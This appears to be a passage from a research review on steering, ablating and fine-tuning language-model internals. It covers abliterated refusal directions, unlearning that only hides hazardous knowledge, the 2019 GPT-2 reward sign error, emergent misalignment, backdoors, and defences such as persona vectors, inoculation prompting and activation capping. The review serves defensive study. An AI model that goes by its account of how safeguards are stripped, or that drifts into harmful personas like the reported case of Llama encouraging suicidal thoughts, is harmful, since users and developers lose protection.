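The obvious way to tell the two explanations apart is to ablate the direction during full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, and to subtract it during LoRA training on insecure code.

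Drake and Eberstadt steered a model towards the direction during full fine-tuning on insecure code. Misalignment was 0.50%, the same as without steering, compared with 0.58% when they steered towards a random direction. They conclude that pushing a model along the direction while it trains can't create broad misalignment. But compensation would also produce this result, since training doesn't have to change the weights to supply what the steering already provides.

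Their main results also come from one model family, and other models behave differently. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code, though OpenAI hasn't reported whether that training changed all the weights. Gemma-2-27B learned to write about twice as much insecure code as its control, but its misalignment rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference that chance could explain. The 0.3% figure therefore doesn't show that full fine-tuning is safe.

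### Reversing a whole weight update

Someone could also try to invert a model's values by reversing everything that fine-tuning changed in its weights, instead of looking for a direction in its activations. If θ₀ holds the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the difference Δ = θ₁ − θ₀ is called a task vector. Subtracting Δ from the original weights might give a model with the opposite values.

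Agarwal and Choudhury (2026), in *Geometry of Values*, fine-tuned two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, to favour one value over another. They used GPT-4o to generate dilemmas that set honesty, justice and respect for autonomy against each other in pairs. In one, a teenager has to decide whether to tell their parents that a younger sibling is lying about homework. Before training, the models mostly chose whichever option came first. After LoRA training, they chose the option for the favoured value more than 98% of the time, and more than 90% of the time on dilemmas written by people.

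Subtracting the whole task vector from the original model produced unusable output. Agarwal and Choudhury suggest that training had taught the models both which value to favour and how to answer in the required format, so reversing all of it damaged both.

They therefore separated the two. They took two models with opposite preferences on another pair of values and averaged their task vectors. The preferences cancel and the shared ability to follow instructions remains. Call this average I. They then removed from Δ everything that lies along I:

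V = Δ − (Δ·I / ‖I‖²) I

This method applies ablation to a change in weights instead of an activation. The final model's weights are θ₀ + γ₁I − γ₂V, which keep the instruction-following part (I) and reverse only the preference (V).

In an invented example, each change has three coordinates, for instruction-following, honesty over justice, and justice over autonomy. Let Δ = (4, 2, 0), and let the opposing pair be (4, 0, 3) and (4, 0, −3). Their average is I = (4, 0, 0), so V = (0, 2, 0). With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5, the new change is (2, −1, 0). The model can still follow instructions but now favours justice over honesty. Plain subtraction would have given (−4, −2, 0), which also reverses the instruction-following coordinate.

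The method worked well. For two of the three value pairs, the 3-billion-parameter model with the reversed preference reached at least 98% of the accuracy of a model trained directly on that preference. For the third pair, it dropped to 85% in Hindi. The smaller model reached at least 80% on every pair. Since the directly trained model scored nearly perfectly, 80% of its accuracy means making the reversed choice in about 78% of dilemmas. Guessing would score about 50%, so the method reversed the model's choices rather than just removing its preference.

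However, this reversal was an easy one, because the researchers had only just trained the preference into models that had none, and both options in each dilemma were decent. The models answered with a single letter, so we don't know whether they could have written a sensible argument for the reversed view. Finding good values of γ₁ and γ₂ also required a set of dilemmas labeled with the desired answers.

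The reversal doesn't extend from one value to another. The vectors for the three pairs of values were more than 80 degrees apart, and combining them failed. A model that combined the vectors for "honesty over justice" and "justice over autonomy" chose almost at random between honesty and autonomy. Someone who wanted to reverse many values this way would probably have to isolate each preference separately.

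### A sign error in 2019

The clearest example of training that optimised for the opposite of what its developers wanted was an accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue passages from books in a more positive tone. People picked the best continuation from each set of four, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. The researchers then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that the reward model scored highly.

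A model that chases such a score alone soon writes nonsense that happens to score well. They therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. For an opening x and a continuation y, the quantity to maximise was

R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)),

where r is the score from the reward model, π is the model in training, ρ is the original model and β sets the strength of the penalty. On average the second term is a KL divergence, the same quantity that Soligo and colleagues later used to keep misalignment narrow.

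While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two errors probably cancelled for the penalty. Reversing the full reward R, which includes the penalty, would have rewarded the model for text to which the original GPT-2 assigned low probability. With the penalty reversed a second time, training maximised −r − β log(π/ρ), which rewarded low scores but still penalised departures from the original GPT-2.

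The mathematics shows why the text stayed fluent. The model that maximises the correct R gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x)·e^(r/β). With the bug, this becomes ρ(y|x)·e^(−r/β). In both cases the original probability is a factor, so text that GPT-2 would almost never write remains rare. Here is an invented example with β = 0.5:

| Continuation | Score r | Original model | Trained as intended | Trained with the bug |
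|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +1 | 60% | 98.8% | 2.7% |
| Unpleasant | −1 | 40% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Gibberish | −1 | 0.0001% | almost 0% | 0.0002% |

The formula has the same form as the one Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for steering, with −1/β as the strength and the reward as the score. But the reward is assigned to a whole continuation, while their formula raises or lowers the probability of one token at a time.

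The instructions had told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. Ziegler and colleagues describe the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

This inversion succeeded where many steering attempts fail because the reward model could rank any continuation from good to bad. The bug reversed that ranking, and millions of training episodes then changed the weights to match. Nobody had to find where GPT-2 represented good and bad. GPT-2 was also a pretrained model without assistant training, so it had no trained aversion to explicit text. The outcome was narrower than a full set of opposite values, since the model converged on the one kind of text that raters liked least.

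The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They suggested letting every rater stop a run, just as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to halt the production line.

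## What does this imply for models whose weights can be altered?

The sign error in GPT-2 happened inside the company training it, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can retrain the model however they like or alter its activations while it runs. Such tampering could remove a safeguard, restore knowledge that the developer tried to delete, or give the model goals opposed to the developer's. The evidence on single directions is highly relevant to removing safeguards, somewhat relevant to restoring knowledge, and much less relevant to giving a model opposed goals.

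### Three threats

A user has reason to remove a safeguard when the model is already capable of something harmful and only its refusal training prevents it. Ablating the refusal direction is often enough, and many people do it. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counted over 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face in November 2026 with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that the refusal direction has been removed. Users have downloaded some of them millions of times.

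Removing a model's refusals achieves little if the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Some developers therefore use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge of a hazardous subject, such as how to break into computer networks. Altering the model along a single direction can restore that knowledge only if unlearning blocked it without deleting it.

A model with opposed goals would do harm without being asked. No simple sign flip seems to produce such a model, and the steering results are fairly reassuring, since the best misalignment direction in Qwen2.5-14B made only about half of the answers bad. But someone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and that can produce opposed goals. The model that Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned to be sadistic usually picked the harmful task and was still capable.

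Most misuse doesn't require a model with opposed goals. A fraudster needs a model that will write a scam email on request, but the model doesn't have to value fraud. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cover misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control, because they know of no substantial evidence that publishing the weights increases that risk. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights.

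A more practical worry is that an abliterated model may also contain a hidden backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to some trigger. Abliteration already changes the weights, so a user can't tell just from finding a difference from the original whether the uploader also added a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction from an existing method for detecting backdoors worked no better than random ones, and no single push disabled the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger.

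### Why refusal is cheap to remove

When a safeguard depends on one direction, it is easy to find and can be removed with little damage to the rest of the model. Comparing average activations is enough to find the direction, and ablating it in a residual stream with 5,120 dimensions leaves the other 5,119 alone. If refusal depended on many dimensions that the model also needed for reasoning, removing it would make the model worse at the harmful task too.

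Researchers had other reasons to think that safety training was superficial. Qi and colleagues called it shallow because it mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, where the model begins either to refuse or to help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2024 which found that low-rank changes to the weights could impair a model's safety. Such changes affect only a few dimensions of each weight matrix, so the parts of the safeguard that they disable must depend on those dimensions.

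*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) summarizes later studies that looked for the components responsible for safety. One traced safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads. Another found that 5% of neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect, and a third found that changing a single neuron could be enough to get past the safeguards. The single-neuron result is less informative than it sounds, because changing one neuron can disable a mechanism that also depends on many others.

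The training data may explain why refusal is so concentrated in one direction. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) studied a 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2 and found that the activation changes from learning the first token of each refusal accounted for the refusal direction. If most refusals in the training data begin with the same words, most examples push the model the same way.

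Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank. If σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of a matrix of changes (the sizes of its independent components, largest first), the stable rank is

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

Stable rank is the sum of the components' squared sizes divided by the largest squared size. For components of size 10, 1 and 1 it is 102/100 = 1.02, so nearly everything lies along one direction. For three components of size 6 it is 108/36 = 3. In Labunets's experiments, training on refusals with varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to ablate. The evidence comes from one small model, but developers could try the remedy with few resources.

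### Training a model to refuse in several ways

A developer can also train a model to refuse without its refusal direction. The method in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) ablates the direction at random during safety training, so the model can lower its loss only by finding another way to refuse. Drake and Eberstadt found a similar effect when training on insecure code, where ablating the misalignment direction seemed to make the model learn the task in another way.

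*Beyond Surface Alignment* computes the refusal direction once, before training. Recomputing it as the model changed gave an unstable direction that often failed to cause refusals when added or prevent them when ablated. The fixed direction was enough to improve alignment in the paper's experiments. However, this training prepares the model only for the removal of that one direction, so refusal could move to a new direction that someone could find.

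*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by repeating the process over several rounds. In each round, the method searches for a direction that controls refusal, suppresses it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse without them. By the end, any one of the directions should be enough to produce a refusal.

There is indirect evidence that this kind of redundancy protects against ablation. Ablating Gemma's preference vector hardly changed its choices, probably because other signals carried the same information. Refusal usually lacks this redundancy, and this training is meant to add it.

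### Fine-tuning doesn't need a direction

An attacker can ignore directions altogether and fine-tune the model instead. Fine-tuning changes all the weights that help lower the loss at once, so the attacker doesn't need to know how many refusal mechanisms there are or where they are.

Suppose, as an invented example, that disabling one mechanism takes a change in the weights of length 1. If a model has four such mechanisms and the changes needed are perpendicular to one another, disabling them all takes a change of length √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. With 100 mechanisms, the length is 10. Compared with disabling one mechanism, finding each of the 100 directions separately would take 100 times as much work, but fine-tuning would have to move the weights only 10 times as far.

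This example may make the attack look easier than it is. If any one of several mechanisms is enough to produce a refusal, weakening one hardly changes the model's answers while the others still work. The loss may then fall slowly at first, and training may need more steps than the distance implies. Labunets tested varied refusals against ablation, so we can't tell from those results how much longer they would last under fine-tuning.

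Casper and colleagues point out that even an attack that takes thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though they don't know whether finding suitable training data would delay attackers. The largest models are more expensive to retrain, and Tse and colleagues expect only well-resourced groups to manage it. But once one group has done so, it can publish the result for everyone else.

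Spreading refusal over more dimensions would mostly block the easiest method, which requires no training and leaves the model's abilities intact. That is still useful, because fine-tuning requires examples of the unwanted behaviour and can damage the model. It might also help prevent accidents, since Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training.

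### Rehearsing the attack

Tamper-resistant training is aimed at fine-tuning itself. One common version simulates an attack during training. Let θ be the model's weights, A(θ) the weights after a simulated attack, H a measure of harmful behaviour and U the loss on useful tasks. Ordinary safety training tries to make H(θ) small, whereas tamper-resistant training minimises

H(A(θ)) + λU(θ),

where λ sets how much the developer cares about keeping the model useful. Suppose one version of a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time now and 90% of the time after the simulated attack, while another gives them 3% of the time now and 30% afterwards. Ordinary safety training prefers the first version and tamper-resistant training prefers the second.

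Developers of such methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the methods, the best ones hold for only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues. The two figures are hard to compare because a step can use many examples. For instance, 300 steps with 32 examples each would use 9,600 examples. Ordinary safety training and unlearning fail sooner, within dozens of steps.

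Outside testers have repeatedly defeated defences that looked strong in their designers' own tests, including some made specifically to resist tampering. One likely reason is that each method trains the model against only a narrow class of attacks. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider variety, but also say that training after pretraining may never remove some kinds of knowledge. Methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. With enough data and training, someone can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to increase how much of each they need.

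### Knowledge that unlearning only hides

A study of individual neurons helps to explain why unlearning is so easy to undo. In the part of each layer that Shone and Dunlap examined, a neuron adds one fixed vector v to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current activation a:

h → h + a·v.

A neuron is therefore like a steering vector whose strength depends on the text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models, including some with backdoors and others with emergent misalignment, with those of the models they came from. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining.

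They also examined publicly available models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity, and concluded that most unlearning methods seem to hide hazardous knowledge without removing it. The test set has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news account of the study. When the models had to pick a letter, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letter choices and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Of the 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

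Recognising the right answer among four is much easier than carrying out a cyberattack, so this doesn't show that the models kept all of their dangerous ability. But it shows that low scores are poor evidence of forgetting. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger had already found in 2024 that when unlearned models were retaught some of the missing facts, they also recovered others, reaching 88% of their original accuracy.

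The methods hide knowledge in two main ways:

- Some work like a backdoor, with text about cybersecurity as the trigger. Such text disrupts the model's internal computation, so it fails to reach the answer. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test belong to this group.
- Others let the answer form in the middle layers and suppress it near the output. They do this partly by making neurons that are active on all text 3 to 50 times as active as before. The increase was several hundredfold for TAR, a method designed to resist tampering.

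This hiding can depend on a very small part of the network. In several of the unlearned models, restoring a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. For two unlearning methods, questions about cybersecurity shifted the activations in a common direction. Removing this shift raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. A single direction can therefore also control access to knowledge that the developer blocked rather than removed.

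The facts themselves are harder to remove. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 puts the number at 44 to 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. After such a change, one model named Borges instead of García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, a sensible guess for someone who doesn't know. A model that still gives the right answer the highest probability after unlearning hasn't lost the fact in this way.

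The reuse of old neurons also helps defenders, who can learn from the original model what each neuron does. Shone and Dunlap used this to audit 68 small LoRA adapters, 58 of which had a hidden behaviour. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, wasn't told what each adapter had learned. It identified the behaviour in 40% of its attempts from the adapted model's output alone, and in 61% when it could also steer along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the model most. Adding information about neurons raised this to 75%. Claude also graded the answers, though it had descriptions of the training to check them against.

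### Leaving the knowledge out

A model can't recover what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text about biological threats from the pretraining data. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, although it discarded many harmless documents. Models trained on the filtered data withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues add that the filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

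The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that filtering training data can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, but may also weaken useful abilities. The advantage over unlearning makes sense, because an attacker has to find data and teach the model the subject from the beginning, rather than just restore a few neurons or remove a direction.

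Filtering has limits even for knowledge. A filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when its prompt included a relevant textbook or paper. An unlearning method helped with this at first, but tampering undid the benefit. Filtering was ineffective in one attempt on gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues think success may depend on details that developers rarely publish. It is also unclear how to filter subjects such as computer security, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

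Filtering training data is the most durable defence against tampering, but it protects a model's knowledge much better than its values. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing work that filtering builds durable safeguards when it removes whole fields of science or engineering, but not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests. A developer can leave out most of virology, but cruelty and deceit appear throughout fiction, history and the news. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found an "evil" direction very early in pretraining, which suggests that a model needs little text to learn about them. A model also has to represent cruelty to recognise and avoid it.

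### What developers test before release

Few developers of open-weight models report that they have tested for tampering. Casper and colleagues took ten of the most downloaded model families from 2025, each from a different organisation, and read the technical documentation:

| Safeguard | Model families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Filtering or curating data for safety | 6 of 10 |
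| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
| Tests of the model after tampering | 1 of 10 |

These figures are minimums, because a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. Casper and colleagues chose the ten families from October 2025 download figures. Only one family, gpt-oss, has tampering tests, and they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had published the results of harmful fine-tuning done before release.

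According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the harmful versions of gpt-oss did not reach its threshold for high capability. OpenAI was measuring how capable the models were without their safeguards, so the result doesn't show that the safeguards held. This reassurance won't last as models improve. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

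Existing tests of tamper-resistant models focus mostly on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested these models thoroughly against several other interventions, such as low-rank changes and attacks on internal activations. Much of the evidence on single directions therefore concerns tampering that existing tests may miss.

Developers can't take back weights once they are published, so some now release models in stages. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model first to selected security partners, then to a wider group through its own servers, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives the developer time to find problems, but it doesn't make the model harder to tamper with once the weights are public.

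### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Some developers keep a model's weights private but let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Bengio and colleagues give GPT-5 as an example. A customer supplies training examples and can use the resulting model, but can't see its weights or activations, and so can't find and ablate a direction.

Withholding a model's weights doesn't rule out changing its values through a hosted fine-tuning service, because fine-tuning doesn't require a known direction. Several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite on the removal of safeguards used such services, and Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning can override the safeguards of hosted models. Emergent misalignment first appeared in GPT-4o, which is a closed model.

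The main difference between fine-tuning through a developer's service and altering downloaded weights is that the developer can intervene in the first case. It can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it, filter requests and answers, close an account, or withdraw a bad version. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because people have their own copies, which they downloaded from Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

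Inspecting the data is probably the weakest of these controls. Reliably detecting disguised harmful examples is still an open problem, and some harmful generalisation comes from harmless examples. In the experiments by Bakman and colleagues, training on advice about choosing farm animals by sex made models more sexist towards people, and a filter would be unlikely to reject such advice. Testing the finished model on topics outside the training data would be more likely to catch the problem.

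All of these controls depend on the weights staying private. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief could run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and could alter it just as anyone can alter an open-weight model they download.

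## Can the same directions be used to protect a model's values?

A developer that controls a model's training, or the servers that run it, can use these directions for defence. It can watch for movement along a bad direction, remove the training pressure that pushes the model that way, or hold the model near its usual character while it runs. Someone who has the weights can skip all of this, so these methods protect mainly against accidents, harmful training data from customers, and conversations that push a hosted model away from its usual character.

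### Watching a trait direction

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, difference-in-means directions for character traits. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the process starts from only a trait's name and a short description. A language model uses these to write pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, and the target model answers under both. The researcher averages the activations over each answer, takes the difference in means, and keeps the vector from the layer where steering works best.

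The projection of a prompt's last token onto this vector predicts how strongly the trait will appear in the answer. A monitor can therefore flag the prompt before the model starts to answer. The monitor needs access to the activations, so the company hosting the model has to run it.

Persona vectors can also screen training data. For each example, the developer projects the training answer and the original model's own answer onto the vector, then subtracts the second projection from the first. Suppose two training answers both score 6 for sycophancy, while the model's own answers to the same questions score 1 and 6. The differences are 5 and 0, so only the first example should make the model more sycophantic.

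*Concept Influence* (2026) compares this measure with influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. On Qwen2.5-7B, filtering by projection difference reduced sycophancy more than influence functions did on every dataset, and was the best of all the methods on two. Methods based on trait vectors also did better on Llama-3.1-8B. However, training on insecure code did not misalign that model, so filtering had no misalignment to prevent on that dataset.

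Better screening would help providers of hosted fine-tuning, but it covers only traits for which someone has built a vector. A provider screening for "evil" and "sycophancy" could easily miss the farm-animal advice that Bakman and colleagues used.

### Adding the bad direction during training

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the activations throughout fine-tuning but not afterwards. Because the steering already supplies that direction, training changes the weights less along it. When Drake and Eberstadt steered away from the direction instead, misalignment increased.

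In *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) used a fairly innocent task: teaching Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff. To the model, a new fact looks much like an invented one, so learning many new facts can make it more likely to invent things in general. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93%, but it also made the model hallucinate more.

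Subtracting the hallucination vector while the finished model ran and adding it during training both brought hallucination back to its original level. Subtracting it cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and lowered the model's MMLU score, while adding it during training left accuracy at 79% and hardly affected MMLU. Adding vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination while training on harmless medical data also barely lowered MMLU scores. A provider could perhaps use this steering during training without knowing whether a customer's data are bad.

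A later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), was less encouraging. Tang, Murillo and colleagues trained three models on data that strongly encourage hallucination, adding the hallucination vector during training at strengths from 0 to 3. They then measured how often the trained models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test.

| Model | Hallucination score at strength 3 | Harmful compliance without steering | Harmful compliance at strength 3 |
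|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Most of the hallucination remained, possibly because Tang and colleagues steered at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. Tang and colleagues' data also encouraged hallucination directly, so training may have pushed the weights more strongly toward it.

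The vector changed refusal much more than hallucination. Steering may mostly have undone damage from training on the hallucination data, which had probably weakened refusal. Llama complied with 61% of the harmful requests after training on these data and with only 8% after training on sycophantic data.

Sycophancy steering had smaller and less consistent effects. Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Qwen2.5-14B's stayed the same, but its compliance with the unsafe questions in XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. These are single runs, so the smaller changes may be noise. MMLU and coherence scores barely changed throughout, so a developer who checked only those would have missed every change in refusal.

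### Removing directions during training

Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, blocks a direction instead of supplying it. Researchers look for interpretable directions in the model's activations using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. They ablate the unwanted directions throughout fine-tuning, then test the model without the ablation. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the PCA version reduced misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B.

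With the direction blocked, the optimiser has to fit the data in some other way. The model may learn the narrow skill the customer wanted, or it may develop the same bad character by another route.

*BLOCK-EM* (2026) identifies a small set of internal features that control misalignment and discourages fine-tuning from strengthening them. Across six kinds of training data, this reduced emergent misalignment by up to 95% without making the model worse at the task it was learning. However, misalignment came back with prolonged fine-tuning, apparently through other features or layers. A provider that blocks a fixed set of features would therefore also have to limit how long customers can train, or keep testing the model during training.

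Blocking a direction during training seems to work better than removing it afterwards. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ablation during fine-tuning prevented misalignment completely, but the same ablation removed only 36% of it in a model that was already misaligned. The rest may have come from other directions, or ablation may be less effective at that stage.

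In the same work, editing the weights to stop them from writing to these directions did no better. Steering with the misalignment directions still took effect at the same strength as before the edit. In a new search of the edited model for these directions, about 97% of what turned up lay inside the space that the edit should have cleared. A developer who only checked that the edited model behaved well in ordinary use could have mistaken the edit for a successful removal.

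Preventative steering and concept ablation both require control of the training run, which a company offering a fine-tuning service has even when a customer supplies the data. The benefit remains in the weights after training, even if the developer publishes them, but anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model again without either method.

### Giving the model a reason for the bad data

A simpler method needs no access to activations. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave it out when they use the model. In one demonstration, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

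The same technique works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment in models trained on datasets of insecure code, reward hacking or unpopular artistic tastes, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction already explains the bad answers, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character.

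This could work because the instruction lowers the loss on bad answers, so training has much less to change. As an invented example, suppose the original model gives a bad answer a probability of 1% normally and 50% when told to be evil. The loss, −log p, is 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it. What the model does learn can also remain dependent on the instruction. The prompt plays much the same role as the added vector in preventative steering.

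Several experiments support this explanation:

- Instructions that looked similar but did not mention the bad behaviour had no protective effect.
- After Tan and colleagues had taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked about as well as asking for Spanish directly. A parallel test with Alice, who writes in capitals, worked less well.
- In Qwen2.5-32B, as Drake and Eberstadt found, inoculation lowered misalignment from insecure code from 4.75% to zero, and the coherence of the model's code rose from 65% to 87%.

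Giving the model a harmless explanation for bad training data might also help protect its values. Tan and colleagues think this is why insecure code causes less misalignment when the prompts present it as teaching material. The evidence for that reduction is mixed, since the teaching version misaligned Qwen2.5-14B slightly more than the ordinary version did.

Inoculation can also weaken a backdoor without naming its trigger. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 secure code examples with 6,000 insecure ones that contained a special marker. Without inoculation, the finished model was misaligned when a prompt contained the marker. An instruction saying that the assistant is evil only when the prompt contains "an unusual token" largely prevented this. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger were much less effective.

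The suppressed trait doesn't disappear. Some system prompts still brought out broad misalignment in the inoculated models, including a short coding prompt that the researchers had not used in training. The wording of the inoculation prompt also matters. On insecure code, prompts that mentioned "malice" worked better than those that mentioned only being "evil".

Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on playful, brief answers while asking for brevity. The trained model was nearly as playful as usual but showed almost none of the brevity. But an instruction can be too strong. Their theory predicts that training will reduce a trait if the instruction brings out more of it than the training rewards, and they saw one such case in their toy tests.

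Anyone who prepares the training data can use inoculation, even on a closed model. Tan and colleagues applied it to GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A customer who wants a misaligned model would leave the instruction out, but a provider could add it to customers' data by default.

### Keeping the assistant in character

The training methods don't help when a conversation leads an unaltered model to take on a different character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that tracks this drift. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the mean over the roles from the mean for the default assistant. This difference, the assistant axis, lies close to the direction along which the roles vary most.

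Consultants and reviewers sit near the assistant end of the direction, and bards, ghosts and tricksters sit at the other. When Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far from the assistant end, the models wrote mystical, poetic prose. Similarly, OpenAI found that subtracting its main assistant feature made GPT-4o whimsical. These results are further evidence that reversing what makes a model a good assistant makes it theatrical rather than malicious.

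Distance from the assistant still matters for safety, because a model further from it can more easily take on a harmful character. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role, then asked it a harmful question. The further the role had moved Qwen from the assistant end, the more often it gave a harmful answer, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role itself also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel about equally far from the assistant.

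Models also drift without an attack. In simulated conversations, all three models stayed close to the assistant end when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one such conversation, Llama ended up encouraging a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Their remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the projection on the axis. If v is the axis as a unit vector and τ the minimum, the rule is

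h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0).

Suppose τ is 5. An activation with a projection of 7 is unchanged, because min(2, 0) is 0. An activation with a projection of 2 gets 3v added, which raises its projection to 5. Like the method of Jin and colleagues for imposing a value, capping changes activations only as much as necessary, so it leaves most ordinary answers unchanged.

Lu and colleagues set the minimum at the 25th percentile of projections from their role-play data, which is roughly the default assistant's usual projection. They applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Capping reduced harmful answers to prompts that assign a harmful role by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. But many attacks still worked, since a reduction of that size would only lower an 80% success rate to about 32%. They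 also chose the layers and the minimum using results from these same tests, so the method may do somewhat worse on new attacks.

The right minimum also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis for Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. Its cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, compared with 0.969 between two English runs. In all 30 other languages, the assistant's normal activations lay below the English minimum. Enforcing the English minimum would therefore alter ordinary, harmless answers in all of them, most of all in languages with little text online.

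The direction transfers across languages better than the minimum does. Across nine languages, steering towards the assistant cut clear help with harmful requests from 51.1% to as little as 22.9%. At high strength, the English axis did about as well as each language's own. Steering away from the assistant along a language's own axis raised harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English one. Yoo and colleagues measured where capping would intervene but did not test how it changes the answers, so it is unknown how much capping would degrade answers in other languages.

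Capping works only while someone applies it. A company that serves the model can build it into the software that generates answers, but a person running downloaded weights can leave it out.

### What a monitor can miss

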